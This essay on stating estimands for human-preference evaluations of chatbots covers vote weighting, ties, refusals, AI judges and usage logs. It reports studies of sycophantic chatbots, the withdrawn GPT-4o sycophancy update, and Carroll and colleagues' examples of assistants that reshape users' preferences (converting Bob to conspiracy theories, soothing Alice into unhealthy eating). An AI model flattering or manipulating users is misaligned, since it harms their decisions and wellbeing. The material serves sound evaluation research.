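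In a different setting, users did not prefer the more flattering chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among those who decided alone. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

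The more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of whose considerations were supportive, barely narrowed the gap. Users rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, so a developer who relied on ratings would have picked the ordinary one, which was the better adviser.

| Study | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Users' approval of the sycophantic one | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
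| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A chatbot that condemned the user's actions | Quality rating 0.46 points higher | Willingness to repair the conflict 0.49 points lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Rated more helpful after each session | Satisfaction with social interactions 0.19 points lower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot | Usefulness rating 0.07 points lower | Less narrowing of the gap between opposite leanings |

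These results are compatible because the studies covered different subjects and compared different chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, approval would rise as a chatbot goes from critical to supportive and fall as it becomes fawning. Immediate approval would then predict the later outcome fairly well for some changes to a model but poorly for others, so a developer needs to measure that outcome at least once to learn which kind of change it is making.

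### Events that interrupt a conversation

A developer who measures later benefit has to follow people for longer, and more can happen to them during that time. In a drug trial, researchers would call many of these occurrences intercurrent events.

| Event | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| The user gives up | There may be no rating, although a user who got a complete answer may also leave without one. |
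| The user regenerates the answer | A later rating applies to a different response from the first. |
| The user switches to another model | The eventual outcome reflects both models. |
| The model refuses | The user judges the refusal, and perhaps the policy behind it, instead of an answer. |
| The developer updates the model | One person's experience covers two versions. |
| The model changes what the user wants | The same rating no longer reflects the same standard. |

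Regenerating an answer is a simple case. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two versions, and the variable is whether a person ends up with a satisfactory answer. With version A, 700 people accept the first answer and 300 ask for another, which satisfies 200 of them. With version B, 760 accept the first answer and 240 ask for another, which satisfies 96.

Under a treatment-policy strategy, the developer counts the final result however the user reached it, and A has the higher success rate, 90% to 86%. Under a composite strategy, having to regenerate counts as a failure, and B has the higher rate, 76% to 70%. The first strategy measures how often people eventually get what they need, which may matter most to someone drafting a contract. The second measures how often the first answer is good enough, which matters more to someone asking for directions while walking.

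Under a hypothetical strategy, the question is how many people would have been satisfied if there had been no regenerate button. The developer would have to specify what people would have done instead, since rewriting the prompt and leaving the site lead to different outcomes. Deleting the conversations in which people regenerated would not answer any of these questions. It would leave the 700 people who accepted A's first answer and the 760 who accepted B's, and the two groups may differ in who they are and what they requested.

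The GPT-4o update is an example of a model changing while people were using it. Within five days, a regular user could have talked to the old version, the update, the update with new instructions, and then an earlier version. Suppose a developer had planned to compare users' satisfaction after four weeks, and that each week with the sycophantic version lowers satisfaction by a lasting 0.1 points. If the developer withdraws that version after one week, the treatment-policy effect is a loss of 0.1 points. The hypothetical effect is the loss of 0.4 points that would have occurred if the version had stayed in place for all four weeks.

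The smaller figure describes the harm the release did. The developer needs the larger one to decide whether to release something similar and keep it, but that figure depends on the assumption that harm builds up evenly, which nobody would have observed after the first week. A composite strategy makes little sense here, since it would count every user of the withdrawn version as a failure because of the company's decision.

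The choice of strategy can easily remain implicit, as it does in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Of the participants assigned to a chatbot, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions. The researchers describe their analysis as following intention-to-treat principles, and they assumed that missing answers would have followed the pattern of similar participants whose answers they had. But most of the participants with later answers had kept talking to their chatbot, so for someone who left the study and stopped using the chatbot, the analysis is closer to a hypothetical strategy, in which everyone continues. The difference is probably small because dropout rates were similar across the groups, but it could matter more for a product that many people abandon.

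### When the model changes the preference

A developer's logs record when a user switches models or regenerates an answer, but they may not show a change in what the user wants, and the user may not report it either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) states its main experimental finding in its title. It also reports no significant difference between the influential chatbot and a control chatbot in how much 53 participants liked them or how convincing they found them. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that approval ratings may not detect this kind of influence.

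Even a developer who could observe the change would have to decide which preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mathematical model. In the model, a person's reward function, the value she puts on each thing an AI system does, depends on her current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100.

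Two natural ways of adding up Bob's rewards are

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t}R_{\theta_t}(a_t),\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t}R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the system's action at step *t*, θ<sub>*t*</sub> is Bob's state of mind at that step, and θ<sub>0</sub> is his state of mind at the start. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten conspiracy items are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the preferences Bob has at each moment. By his initial preferences they are worth −1,000. A system trained on the first sum will therefore convert him, since one bad experience buys nine good ones.

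Using initial preferences avoids this but creates another problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can't act at all in many settings.

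Their examples depend on the numbers they chose, as they acknowledge. But they also point out that, whatever the numbers, the same equations could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as someone coming to enjoy a subject he used to dread. The mathematics alone therefore cannot determine whether the earlier or the later preferences deserve more weight.

The clinical strategies have the same difficulty. A treatment-policy strategy would use people's final ratings, so a model could do well by lowering their standards. Using only ratings from before their preferences changed would favour whatever they wanted at first. A composite strategy that counted every change as a failure would penalize a chatbot even when people's preferences changed because it taught them something. Restricting the claim to people whose preferences would not change would leave out everyone the concern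 is about.

A hypothetical strategy seems the most promising, because it could estimate what a user would think of the conversation if the model had not influenced her improperly. But the developer would then have to define improper influence. A user who changes her mind because of a good argument has also been influenced, and her earlier opinion of the response may be the less reliable one. In PIONEER 1, researchers could argue about whether to count blood sugar after a rescue drug, but the laboratory test still measured the same thing. A chatbot, by contrast, can change the user preferences that the developer is using to judge it.

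This is also a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health eventually produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to change her habits. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. A survey months later would record a success, although the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would therefore detect flattery that people come to regret, but not influence that leaves them content.

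A developer could partly guard against this by asking people at the start what they hope to achieve, and later measuring both their satisfaction and their progress towards that goal. When the two measures conflict, the developer should report both. Combining them into one score would require the developer to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice has more authority, and the data don't determine the answer.

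### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out much of what matters to them. A person may also have values that she cannot trade off on a single scale, but a reward function would have to put them on one. Preferences change and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what alignment with even one person's preferences would mean. Adding up many people's preferences also does not show that the result is good for them or morally acceptable.

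"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good human assistant does not praise every plan, even if the employer enjoys the praise, so the April update would fail this standard whatever a long-term survey found.

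The proposal also changes how to read existing data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes the argument that annotators comparing two responses usually judge which one better meets certain criteria in a particular context, rather than report what the eventual users want. This fairly describes InstructGPT's labelers, who followed written instructions. It fits thumbs ratings less well, because nobody tells ChatGPT's users what standard to apply.

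The objection is a good reason to change the variable, but any replacement still needs a definition. Someone has to decide who judges whether a response meets the standard, which conversations they judge, and what happens when they disagree. Requiring agreement among everyone with a stake still requires deciding whom to include and how to combine their views. Standards can also go out of date, as a fixed set of preferences can.

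In April 2025, OpenAI already had a written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers knew the document well. When some of them reported that the model felt slightly off, they were making the kind of judgement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, and it had no rule for how strong the testers' doubts had to be to stop a release, so it followed the users' ratings.

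Cheng and colleagues give one such definition. Their action endorsement rate is the share of a model's responses that explicitly approve of what the user did, among those that explicitly approve or disapprove. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. This measure is independent of whether the poster enjoyed the response, but it depends on the norms of the Reddit users who judged the posts. The researchers found similar results with judgements from other people.

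The rate also depends on which responses researchers count. On 3,027 general requests for advice, they excluded responses that were neutral or only implicitly approving, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. That left 885 responses, or 29%, for the typical model. A developer who replaced thumbs ratings with this measure would have to state the exclusion, because a model could lower its rate by endorsing users implicitly instead of openly.

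## One model comparison with its estimand stated in full

Suppose a company runs a chat service on model B and is thinking of switching to model A. It uses a banner in its app to invite people to compare the two models' responses to their own prompt, and 1,000 people vote once each. Model A gets 564 votes. The company wants to announce that "users prefer model A to model B".

The raw win rate is 56.4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. But 800 of the voters were under 35, and 60% of them chose A. Only 42% of the 200 older voters did. Among all users of the service, 30% are under 35. Weighting the two groups to match gives

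$$0.30\times 60\%+0.70\times 42\%=47.4\%$$

and the margin grows to about 5 points, because 70% of the weight now rests on 200 people. The interval runs from 42.5% to 52.3%. The votes no longer support the announcement, although they do not establish that users prefer B either.

The company had also left out the 6% of conversations in which A refused to answer. B answered every prompt. If each refusal counts as a loss for A, and A refuses equally often in both age groups, A's win rate is 0.94 × 47.4%, or about 44.6%. The margin of error is slightly under 5 points, so the interval ends just above 49%, and the data now favour B.

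*Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) uses the term "claimed estimand" for the quantity that a study's plain-language conclusions describe, which may differ from the one its analysis targets. The company's claimed estimand is the preference of its users, but its 56.4% estimates the preference of people who respond to a banner, on prompts that A did not refuse.

### The statement

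The company could have avoided the mismatch by writing down the five attributes used in drug trials before it collected any votes. The versions and dates here are invented.

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Model A, version 3.1, as released on 2 November 2026, compared with model B, version 5.0, as released on 20 October 2026. Both use the company's standing instructions (version 12), medium reasoning effort and web search, with memory off and a limit of 800 words. Neither model changes during the study. |
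| Population | Adults who used the service in October 2026, each counting equally; 30% are under 35. For each person, one prompt picked at random from those she sends during the two-week study, with one response from each model. |
| Variable | Her answer to "Which response would you rather have received?", given straight after reading both, without the models' names and with the left-right order random. She can choose A, B or "no preference". |
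| Intercurrent events | If one model refuses, it loses. If both refuse, they tie. Two trained people decide what counts as a refusal. If she leaves without answering, the study estimates the choice she would have made if the page had required one. |
| Summary measure | A's average score over users, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. |

As long as B never refuses, the estimand is

$$\theta=\sum_g w_g\,(1-r_g)\,p_g$$

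where *w<sub>g</sub>* is age group *g*'s share of users, *r<sub>g</sub>* is how often A refuses that group, and *p<sub>g</sub>* is A's average score in the group when both models answer. The company would announce that users prefer A only if the whole 95% interval for θ lay above 50%.

### What changes in the study

The entry for population has the largest effect on recruitment. The company should invite a random sample of its October users instead of using a banner, and remind those who do not reply. If 30% of the 1,000 voters were under 35, the margin for the population result would be about 3.1 points instead of 4.9. With the banner's mix of ages, the company would need about 2,570 votes to get the 3.1-point margin.

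The expected difference determines how many votes to collect. If A's true score is 47.4%, a matched sample needs about 2,800 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that the score is below 50%. The banner's mix would need about 7,200. Both figures assume one vote per person. Five votes from each of 200 people would give less information than 1,000 votes from different people, because someone who likes A's style on one prompt will probably like it on the next.

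The banner vote had no tie button. Suppose that 35% of voters in each age group had no preference and picked a side at random. If the company had offered a tie button and counted each tie as half a win, A's score would still be 47.4% on average. If it had dropped the ties instead, A would have 46.0% of the remaining votes after weighting and 59.8% before weighting.

Dropping ties also changes the mix of prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was. The remaining votes therefore come disproportionately from harder prompts and more subjective ones. A company whose customers mostly ask simple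 factual questions would want to know that switching models will make no difference to many of them, so it should report the share of ties separately.

Tang and colleagues also found that four rating systems predicted votes 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored ties while updating the ratings. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons ended in a draw. These findings are reasons to choose a different estimator for ranking many models, but they do not settle whether a tie should count in a claim about what users prefer.

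Refusals need a definition because people and programs can disagree about what counts as one. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts and used several AI judges to classify the responses. One judge labelled 58.1% of them non-responsive, while two others labelled 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses that way. Manual inspection showed that the first judge was wrong, since the responses contained long technical answers. If a faulty judge doubled A's apparent refusal rate from 6% to 12%, A's score in the example would fall from 44.6% to 41.7%.

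The sensitivity analysis would first test the assumption that A refuses both age groups equally often. A 6% refusal rate means about 64 refusals in 1,064 conversations. If A refused only people under 35, θ would be 46.1%, and if it refused only older people, θ would be 40.3%. Both values are below 50%, so the result does not depend on this assumption. If 10% of invited users in each group also left without choosing, A would have to win 99% of their comparisons to reach 50%, which is impossible if it refuses 6% of them.

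### Uneven votes and AI judges

Weighting by age works when the company has enough votes in each group. With many models, languages and topics, some combinations will have few votes or none. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such sparse data that starts by defining the target. Let μ(*x*) be the true probabilities of a win, loss or tie between each pair of models on prompt *x*. The analyst chooses a function *F* that turns those probabilities into scores, and the estimand is the average of *F*(μ(*x*)) over prompts. *F* can give Borda scores or Bradley–Terry scores, without assuming that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

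To estimate the average, a machine-learning model first predicts the probabilities, and the actual votes then correct its errors. For A's score against B, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i)+\frac{s_i}{\pi(x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if there is a vote on case *i* and 0 if not, π(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the chance of getting a vote on such a case, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the result.

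Suppose the company samples 300 younger and 700 older users and gets votes from 240 and 100 of them. A poor prediction model gives every user a 55% chance of preferring A, or 550 expected wins. The younger voters choose A 60% of the time, 5 points more than predicted. Each of them represents 1.25 users, so the correction adds 240 × 1.25 × 0.05 = 15 wins. The older voters choose A 42% of the time, 13 points less than predicted. Each of them represents 7 users, so the correction subtracts 100 × 7 × 0.13 = 91 wins. The corrected estimate is 474 wins out of 1,000, or 47.4%, compared with the predicted 55%. A model that predicted well from the content of each prompt would also reduce the margin of error.

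In simulations with 1,000 prompts, Frauen and colleagues' 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true values 94% of the time, compared with 17% without the correction. The method assumes that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a vote, and that whether someone votes is unrelated to her preference once the analyst accounts for the recorded context. Voluntary voting can easily violate the second assumption, for example if people who are annoyed with A are more likely to vote.

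They also derive a rule for spending a limited budget. It allocates more votes where people disagree and where the result affects the scores most, and fewer where votes are expensive. If an older person's vote costs four times as much as a younger person's, older people should make up about 54% of the voters instead of 70%. In their simulations, the rule reduced the average error only slightly compared with random collection.

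An AI judge can supply cheap verdicts on many more prompts than people can read. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine the two sources while keeping human preference as the target. For a single pair of models and a random sample of prompts, their estimator is

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{other}}-\bar f_{\text{voted}}\big)$$

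Here ȳ is A's average score in the human votes, and the two averages of *f* are the judge's average scores for A on other prompts and on the prompts people voted on. Suppose people give A 47.4% on 1,000 prompts. The judge gives A 55% on those prompts but 53% on 30,000 others, which suggests that the 1,000 prompts happened to suit A. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 46.4%. The judge's general bias towards A cancels out because it affects both averages.

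The method chooses λ from the data and sets it close to zero when the judge is uninformative. With plenty of other prompts, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce a margin of error of 3.1 points to about 2.5.

For a full ranking, Sargent and colleagues fix the distribution of prompts and give every pair of models equal weight in the target. Arena and similar sites show some pairs more often than others, so the method divides each vote's contribution by the probability of showing that pair. These probabilities must be known, stay above a minimum, and settle over time, and the site must choose each pair before the vote. The judge's extra prompts must also come from the same population as the voters' prompts.

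They simulated 10,000 votes on ten models. With human votes alone and randomly sampled pairs, they correctly certified the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating votes on models that might be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. When they relied on the judge alone, there was at least one pair of models for which the 90% intervals almost never contained the true difference. However, a reward model cast the "human" votes, and an AI judge may predict another AI model's choices better than people's.

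### Usage logs and self-written prompts

The company might prefer to skip the vote and compare ratings from ordinary use, but this can give the wrong answer if users choose their own model. Suppose half of the users like brief responses, which A gives, and half like detailed ones, which B gives.

| Users | Choose A | Satisfied with A | Satisfied with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like brief responses | 90% | 90% | 70% |
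| Like detailed responses | 10% | 40% | 80% |

In the logs, 85% of A's users and 79% of B's would be satisfied. But if everyone used A, 65% would be satisfied, compared with 75% if everyone used B. More logs would not correct this discrepancy, because the people who chose A differ from the people who chose B.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to recover the right comparison by adding a small experiment and a replay. In the experiment, the company assigns models at random, so it can learn how users on average rate a given response to a given prompt. In the replay, it runs both models on stored prompts. The value of a model is then

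$$\mu(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim a(x)}\big[r(x,m)\big]$$

where *m* is a response that model *a* gives to prompt *x*, and *r* is the average rating that such a response received in the experiment. The logs are not needed to identify this quantity. They can only make the estimate of *r* more precise.

Besides random assignment, the proof assumes that the replay reproduces what users would have received and that the experiment included similar responses. It also assumes that ratings mean the same thing in the logs and the experiment, that the experiment's prompts come from the target population, and that users' hidden tastes affect a response only through the recorded prompt. The last assumption fails in multi-turn conversations, because a user who wants more detail asks for it, which changes what the model writes next.

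Jin and Syrgkanis tested several estimation methods on stored news summaries from 20 models, using AI judges' scores as ratings. With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 from a randomized experiment, the best method that used the logs recommended better models than the experiment alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better. Logs therefore seem most useful when the experiment is very small. They simulated the logs and experiments from the stored scores, so results could differ on a real service.

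The company would also have to change its claim, because the estimand would now be a difference in average ratings of single responses, not the share of people who would choose one response over another.

The same problem can affect the training of reward models. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat a prompt and two responses as the treatment, and a person's choice between the responses as the outcome. Each person has a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of responses, which is the choice she would make if she saw them, but researchers observe only a few of these. Three assumptions are enough to predict the average choice for any prompt and pair: the recorded choice is the person's potential outcome for what she saw (consistency), what people see is unrelated to their potential choices (unconfoundedness), and every combination of prompt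 and responses has some chance of appearing (positivity).

Self-written prompts can violate unconfoundedness. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts write 90% of the specialized questions in the data, and 80% of experts but only 20% of non-experts prefer the technical answer. The technical answer would then win 74% of the comparisons on those questions. On a website where non-experts ask 90% of such questions, it would win only 26%.

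Whether this is a flaw depends on the estimand. The company's statement is about how its users judge responses to their own prompts, so the link between people and prompts is part of the estimand, and the company should not try to remove it. A developer who trains on the same votes but deploys the model elsewhere has a different estimand and does need to account for that link.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and added artificial labels for how each response would fare under the other criterion. When the criterion always matched the type of prompt in training, three kinds of reward model all scored just below 55% on new prompts paired with the other criterion, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. A model that learned a shared representation of the text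 before applying either criterion did better than one that took the criterion as an extra input, but it could not make up for a lack of mismatched examples. The researchers recommend experiments that deliberately vary who sees which prompts and responses.

### Agreement with a reference ordering

Developers also test whether a model ranks existing responses in the same order as a reference, such as a group of annotators. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the estimand behind such a test as

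$$A_M=P\big[S_M(x,y^+)>S_M(x,y^-)\big]$$

where *y*<sup>+</sup> is the response that the reference prefers, *y*<sup>−</sup> is the one it rejects, and *S<sub>M</sub>* is a score that model *M* gives to a response. The probability covers a stated distribution of prompts and pairs. A benchmark's accuracy is an estimate of *A<sub>M</sub>*, and 738 independent pairs are enough to bring it within 5 points of the true value with 95% confidence, whatever that value is.

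Li tested eight Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 5,120 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each response's score was the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. Agreement with the benchmark's preferences rose from 61.5% for the smallest model to 77.1% for the largest model trained to follow instructions. Agreement was generally high on pairs about code and lower on pairs about safety, refusals and deliberately tricky cases, so a different mix of pairs would change the overall figure.

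This estimand is clear, but it does not measure whether people like what a model writes. A model could rank other models' responses well but write poor ones itself. Li also warns that a probable response is not necessarily useful, and that the sample-size formula does not account for mislabelled pairs or a benchmark that differs from the intended population. If the company announced that A was "better aligned with human preferences" because of a higher *A<sub>M</sub>*, it would be making a different claim from its statement.

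### Objections to requiring a statement

A developer may compare many versions of a model before each release, and recruiting a matched sample for every comparison would be slow and expensive. Small teams and universities would find this hardest, while large companies could afford the samples and the statisticians. Some developers might stop using human votes and rely on tests that are easier to describe.

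But stating the estimand costs little. Collecting data for an ambitious target is the expensive part, and a developer can state a modest target instead, such as the preferences of people who responded to a banner. In the example, a matched sample would have needed no more votes than the company already had, although each vote might have cost more. AI judges can also save money. When Sargent and colleagues simulated an evaluation with realistic prices for running the models, their method cut costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, at about the same precision. They also prove that no well-behaved method can estimate a pair's win rate at the usual rate of precision if the chance of collecting human votes on that pair falls to zero, because people's choices vary in ways that no judge can predict. Cost is a good reason to limit the requirement to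 published claims, and to make narrower claims when money is short.

More fundamentally, a table with five entries can make a study look more rigorous than it is. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue that the ICH guideline's "while on treatment" strategy describes what to do with the data but leaves the estimand unspecified. They also object that nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum and that some hypothetical scenarios could never happen. A developer could similarly fill in every row of the table and still describe something that no one could estimate from any data.

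They recommend describing a "target trial" instead, which is the randomized trial that would answer the question. Its protocol covers who is eligible, which treatment strategies participants follow, how researchers assign those strategies, what the outcome is, when follow-up starts and ends, and which comparison matters. A strategy can include events that the ICH guideline would handle separately. For a chat service, a strategy might be "use A for four weeks, but switch to B if A refuses twice". Hernán helped develop this framework, so his preference for it is unsurprising, but it provides a good test: a developer that cannot describe a trial that would measure its estimand should choose a different estimand. The company's statement passes because the company could invite users at random, show them both responses and require an answer.

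The margin of error can also give false confidence, since it covers only chance. If 45.7% of all older users preferred A, rather than the 42% of older volunteers who did, A and B would tie before counting refusals, and the votes alone cannot rule that out. Stating the estimand does not remove this uncertainty, but it specifies the population the volunteers are meant to represent, so readers can ask how well they do.

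Perhaps the most serious objection is that developers will choose whichever target makes their model win. A complete statement could then make the result harder to criticize, because it would be accurate. The company has to choose a population and decide how to count refusals and ties, which gives it eight possible results. With 35% ties, as before, A's win rate would be:

| Refusals | Ties | Ages as among voters | Ages as among users |
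|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Half a win | 56.4% | 47.4% |
| Excluded | Dropped | 59.8% | 46.0% |
| Count as losses | Half a win | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Count as losses | Dropped | 54.5% | 41.9% |

The company could publish 59.8% with a full and truthful description. The choice is a problem for honest developers too. When Frauen and colleagues analysed votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, three reasonable definitions of a score produced somewhat different rankings from the same data.

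If the company published a dated statement before the votes, it could not pick the best of the eight results afterwards, though it could still predict which target would favour A. Readers of the full statement could also see that 80% of the voters behind the 59.8% were under 35, which matters here because the choice of population decides the winner, as the table shows. A buyer or regulator can set the target itself, so that every developer has to use the same one.

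People use general-purpose models in many countries for tasks that nobody anticipated, and a new model can change who uses the service and what they ask. Any single population may therefore seem arbitrary, and an average over all users may not describe any of them. Li similarly argues that no finite set of benchmark pairs should count as a measure of generic alignment unless someone designed it to represent that target.

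This is a strong argument against a single headline figure, but it applies at least as much to the claim that "users prefer A", which also refers to a population without naming it. The company can publish the results for each group and let readers combine them. If refusals are excluded and a share *w* of a reader's own users are under 35, A's expected win rate is 42% + 18% × *w*, which is above 50% when *w* is more than 44%. If refusals count as losses, *w* must be more than 62%. A school and a retirement community could reach different decisions from the same study. The calculation assumes that a reader's users have similar preferences to people of the same age in the study, which would be doubtful for a service in another language.

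Developers increasingly train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. Surveying the public about whether a proof is correct, or weighting the answers by age, would make little sense. If this kind of training keeps growing, human preferences may matter less to how models behave.

A developer making a claim about proofs can leave people out of the population, but it still has to state which problems it used, how many attempts the model had, and how it combined the results. Many other tasks are only partly checkable. Jin and Syrgkanis scored attempted repairs to real software by whether they fixed the problem and by other qualities, such as how small and focused the change was. When the weight on a successful fix rose past about a quarter of its maximum, a different method of estimating the best coding agent came out ahead. A program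 can check whether the tests pass, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give that result relative to how easily other programmers can review the change.
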